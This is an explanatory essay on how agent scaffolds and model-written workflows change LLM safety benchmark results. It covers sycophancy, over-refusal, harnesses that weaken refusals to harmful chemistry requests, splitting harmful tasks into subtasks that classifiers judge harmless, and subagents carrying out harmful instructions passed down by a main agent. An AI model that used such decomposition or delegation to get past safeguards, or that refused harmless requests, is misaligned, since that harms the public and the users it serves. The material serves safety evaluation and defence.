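- The sycophancy set has 500 opinion questions in which the user signals a preferred answer. The safe choice is the one that resists.

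The first scaffold was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt. In the second, a critic (the same model with different instructions) reviewed each answer, and the model could revise it once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, answered them separately and combined the results.

With direct access, 75.9% of answers were safe, compared with 75.1% in the ReAct loop and 75.0% with the critic. Both differences are within the two-point margin Gringras had set in advance for treating results as practically equal. Map-reduce lowered the safe share to 68.6%, a drop of 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more unsafe answer per 14.

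### How map-reduce lost the answer options

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. Suppose that a question describes two job applicants, asks which one struggled with computers, and offers three options: the older applicant, the younger one, or "can't be determined". Map-reduce handles it in three steps:

1. One model call reads the whole question and writes sub-questions, such as "What does the passage say about each applicant?"
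2. Separate calls, known as workers, each answer one sub-question. A worker sees only its sub-question, so it doesn't know that "can't be determined" is an option.
3. A final call reads the original question, its options and the workers' answers, and picks an option.

Gringras recorded the inputs in 150 map-reduce runs. Answer options appeared in 75 of the 150 inputs to the first step, but in only 8 of the 423 inputs to workers. The final call can still choose correctly, but it has to weigh answers that workers usually produced without the options.

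To measure how much this mattered, Gringras reran 200 questions with the options added to every worker's prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers with direct access, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored. It therefore recovered

(186 − 157) ÷ (189 − 157) ≈ 91%

of the loss. DeepSeek V3.2 recovered 66%, Mistral Large 2 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama 4 none. The new prompts also told workers to consider the options, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the options themselves.

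Part of the 7.3-point drop therefore reflects a mismatch between the scaffold and the test. Most real requests don't come with lettered options, so users wouldn't run into this exact problem. Question format also affects safety scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment, five models resisted sycophancy in 33.7% of multiple-choice answers and 53.3% of free-text answers to the same questions. Some of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a model scored the free-text ones.

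In the format experiment, free-text answers scored higher on all three safety benchmarks, so the free-text format alone can't explain why map-reduce scored lower. The models in that experiment saw the full question, but the map-reduce workers had lost information. A subagent in a generated workflow can also lose information when its prompt leaves out a condition or a warning.

### What the averages hide

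The table shows the change from direct access in percentage points. The Gemini row leaves out sycophancy because a different Gemini model answered those questions.

| Model | Safe with direct access | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
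| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | – |

On sycophancy, map-reduce made Opus 4.6 much worse and Llama 4 much better, while the average over five models rose by only 0.4 points. Opus may have done worse because it often copied the user's politics, values or opinions into its sub-questions. It resisted sycophancy in 18.7% of the cases where it copied them and in 46.0% of the cases where it didn't, though this doesn't prove that the copying caused the difference.

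The average score can also improve while a model gets worse at refusing harmful requests. Map-reduce raised the average on XSTest and OR-Bench by 8.4 points. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 37.1% of harmless requests instead of 57.1%. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful requests, 83.2% instead of 94.4%.

The critic had a similarly mixed effect on BBQ. Accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on questions the passage left open, but fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on questions it answered. In a follow-up, Gringras kept the number of model calls the same and changed only the review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than four points for every model, while aggressive warnings about bias lowered it by 2.3 to 22.0 points. The wording of the instructions mattered more than the number of steps, and in a model-written workflow the main agent writes new instructions for each task.

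The type of scaffold explained 0.5% of the variation in outcomes and the choice of benchmark 15.1%, but a scaffold can still have a large effect in a particular case. For DeepSeek V3.2 on TruthfulQA, the best and worst arrangements were 47.5 points apart. The scaffold's overall share is small because the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty (with direct access, 90.8% of answers were safe on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy) and because opposite effects of a scaffold cancel out in an average.

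Gringras also estimated how much the differences between the models' overall safety scores would persist with other scaffolds and benchmarks, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, which is too wide to show whether a combined safety score is useless or very good. Gringras concludes that a single combined score should not determine whether a model is released, and that each configuration needs its own test.

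That conclusion seems right, but the study doesn't show how safe agents are in general. Gringras wrote all three scaffolds in advance and gave them no tools that could affect anything outside the conversation. The tests cover bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and over-refusal, so a model could pass all of them and still delete a live database. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus's results, map-reduce lowered scores by 5.6 points instead of 7.3.

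### Harmful requests inside a harness

In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) tested misuse more directly. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first without a harness and then in five harnesses built for scientific work. For plain requests, they counted a failure if the model gave a harmful answer in at least one of three attempts.

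The results depended on both the model and the harness. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of the plain requests without a harness and on 2% to 72% inside the five harnesses. With the newer GPT-6-Luna, no harness raised the failure rate on plain requests. But when an automated attacker kept rewriting each request in response to the model's replies, its success rate against GPT-6-Luna rose from 2% without a harness to between 8% and 30% with one. One harness lowered the success rate of the same kind of attack against GPT-5.2 from 56% to 36%.

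GPT-5.5 judged all the answers, so some it counted as harmful may have been chemically wrong. The experiment also can't show which part of a harness weakened the refusals. It is still good evidence that a bare model's refusals don't reliably carry over to a harness, because the comparison used the same model and requests.

Lee and colleagues recommend repeating safety tests whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or the orchestration changes. Nobody can follow this advice literally when a model writes its own workflows, because the orchestration changes with every task.

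### When each part looks harmless

A workflow can also hide the purpose of a harmful request, because each subagent receives only its own part. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful tasks into about six subtasks each, and three safety classifiers labeled about 97% of the subtasks harmless when given them one at a time. The benchmark uses tasks chosen to split this way, so the figure shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary use.

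*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) examined agents that operate a computer and found that when Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 refused, they almost always did so at the first step. A model that checks a request mainly at the start may miss a danger that only becomes clear later. If it first sees a harmless-looking subtask, it may have no reason to refuse.

*Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents on 49 hazardous tasks with pairs in which a main agent could pass work to a subordinate running on the same model. The subordinate saw only the main agent's instruction, not the original request. The table gives shares of all 49 tasks.

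| Model | Single agent complied fully | Main agent passed on the harmful intent | Subordinate carried out its instruction fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4% | 6.1% | 4.1% |
| GPT-5 | 22.4% | 2.0% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5% | 2.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3% | 30.6% | 63.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6% | 65.3% | 77.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 20.4% |

Ying and colleagues compare the first and last columns and conclude that delegation increased harm for four of the six models. But the last column includes instructions from which the main agent had removed the harmful intent. With GPT-5, nearly all the instructions that the subordinate carried out were of this kind, and some may have been harmless. The evidence is clearest for Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2, whose main agents passed on the harmful intent more often than the single agents complied.

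Some evidence supports the researchers' view that rewriting often left the danger in place. When they gave the subordinates simulated tools, GPT-5 subordinates made malicious tool calls on 34.7% of the tasks. A harder problem to dismiss is that the experiment can't fully separate the effect of delegation from that of pressure. The main agents worked under pressure, such as a deadline, and the single agents did not.

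Defences also had uneven effects. Making agents traceable for what they delegated cut DeepSeek-V3.2's harmful delegation from 65.3% to 6.1%, but raised full execution by GPT-5's subordinates from 36.7% to 53.1%.

Reviewing the whole script before the run can help, but the reviewer also needs the user's request, because a list of steps doesn't necessarily reveal their purpose. In one experiment in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a task's subtasks as one sequence and still ran a malicious script.

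Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that refusal training suits harmful text but not harmful actions, because whether an action is safe depends on where the agent is working and what its user has authorised. They propose enforcing least privilege outside the model, when the agent acts. This protects against a subagent that deletes files without authorisation, even if its prompt looked harmless. It can't stop a group of subagents from assembling dangerous information through reads and writes that are each permitted, so the combined result still has to be checked.

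### Workflows that no tester has tried

A developer can't test a model in every harness in advance, even when people write the harnesses. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) points out that anyone with access to a model can build it into a harness that the model's developer neither made nor controls. The model therefore has to behave safely in harnesses it wasn't tested in. Model-written workflows create the same problem inside the developer's own product, since each script can be a new harness.

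Gringras ran a pilot with a recursive language model, in which the model decides what to ask in each further call. Roughly 78% to 88% of those calls included the answer options, but none included the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions. Map-reduce had kept the instructions but lost the options. The pilot was too small to show how this affects safety, with as few as five questions for one of the models. It does show that testing one harness can miss the loss of information that occurs in another.

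Gringras therefore recommends measuring how many of the final model calls receive the instructions that matter for safety. A test run of a Claude Code script can provide this count, using prepared answers in place of real subagents.

An evaluator can also sample workflows, as in a capability test, by having the model write a new script for each attempt. The safety score should cover what the subagents do as well as what they write. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), which uses simulated financial transactions, usefully separates what a model says, which violations it attempts and which of them take effect. If a permission rule blocks a forbidden payment, the system is safe on that occasion, but the model has still attempted a violation.

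A clean result from such a sample has limits. If n independent runs produce no serious violation, the true rate could still be as high as about

3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. After 100 clean runs, it could be 3%, which would mean up to 30,000 violations in a million similar runs. The bound also covers only tasks like those in the test. For rare but severe harm, sampling can't replace enforced limits on what subagents can do.

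### Safety frameworks and system cards

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which explain how they decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, and system cards, which report a model's test results. According to Gringras, Anthropic's framework was the first to use scaffolds in tests for dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The companies have not used scaffolds for the bias, sycophancy and truthfulness benchmarks in their system cards. A good harness in a capability test helps show how much harm a model could do, but it doesn't show whether the model still refuses harmful requests in that harness.

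The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about drawing out their models' full abilities. The reported methods include flexible token limits in cyberattack tests and repeated attempts in tests on weapons. It covers models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it predates the launch of dynamic workflows and has little information about how developers test that feature.

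### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models has more detailed provisions on harnesses. It is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

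The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the English text. The chapter formally covers models, not the systems built from them, but it asks developers to consider the software and computing power that people will foreseeably combine with a model. Several provisions bear on harnesses:

| Subject | What the developer commits to |
|---|---|
| Tests before release | Use methods that match those of likely misusers, and match the expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access" |
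| Safeguards | Test whether they work, including when people try to get around them |
| Later improvements | Leave a safety margin for capability gains after the test and for abilities the test missed |
| Monitoring | Watch how the model behaves in the developer's own products |
| Updates | Revise the risk report when new tools, more computing power or new integrations materially change what the model can do or how people use it |

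METR (2025) drew on the code to write a sample safety framework that sets points throughout development at which a company runs lighter or full evaluations. A company could treat a major change to its harness as one of those points.

The code's provisions fit fixed harnesses fairly well. For a model that writes its own workflows, "equivalent scaffolding" should probably mean testing the model with the workflow feature it is expected to have in use, because one standard script wouldn't match that use. The code doesn't specify how many scripts a developer should try.

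The deadline for reporting on such features is also unclear. If a deliberate change to a model requires a new risk report, the developer has to finish the report before releasing the change. This rule might not apply to a new workflow feature, because the feature leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it might apply because the code also counts versions with access to different tools as versions of a model. When an outside company improves its own harness, the model's developer only has to update the report within a reasonable time of learning that the change undermines its safety case.

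The code also covers only systemic risks. Every signatory must assess four: loss of control, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A workflow that deletes one company's files or gives its customers biased answers would usually fall outside those four, so the company that deploys it has to test for such failures itself.
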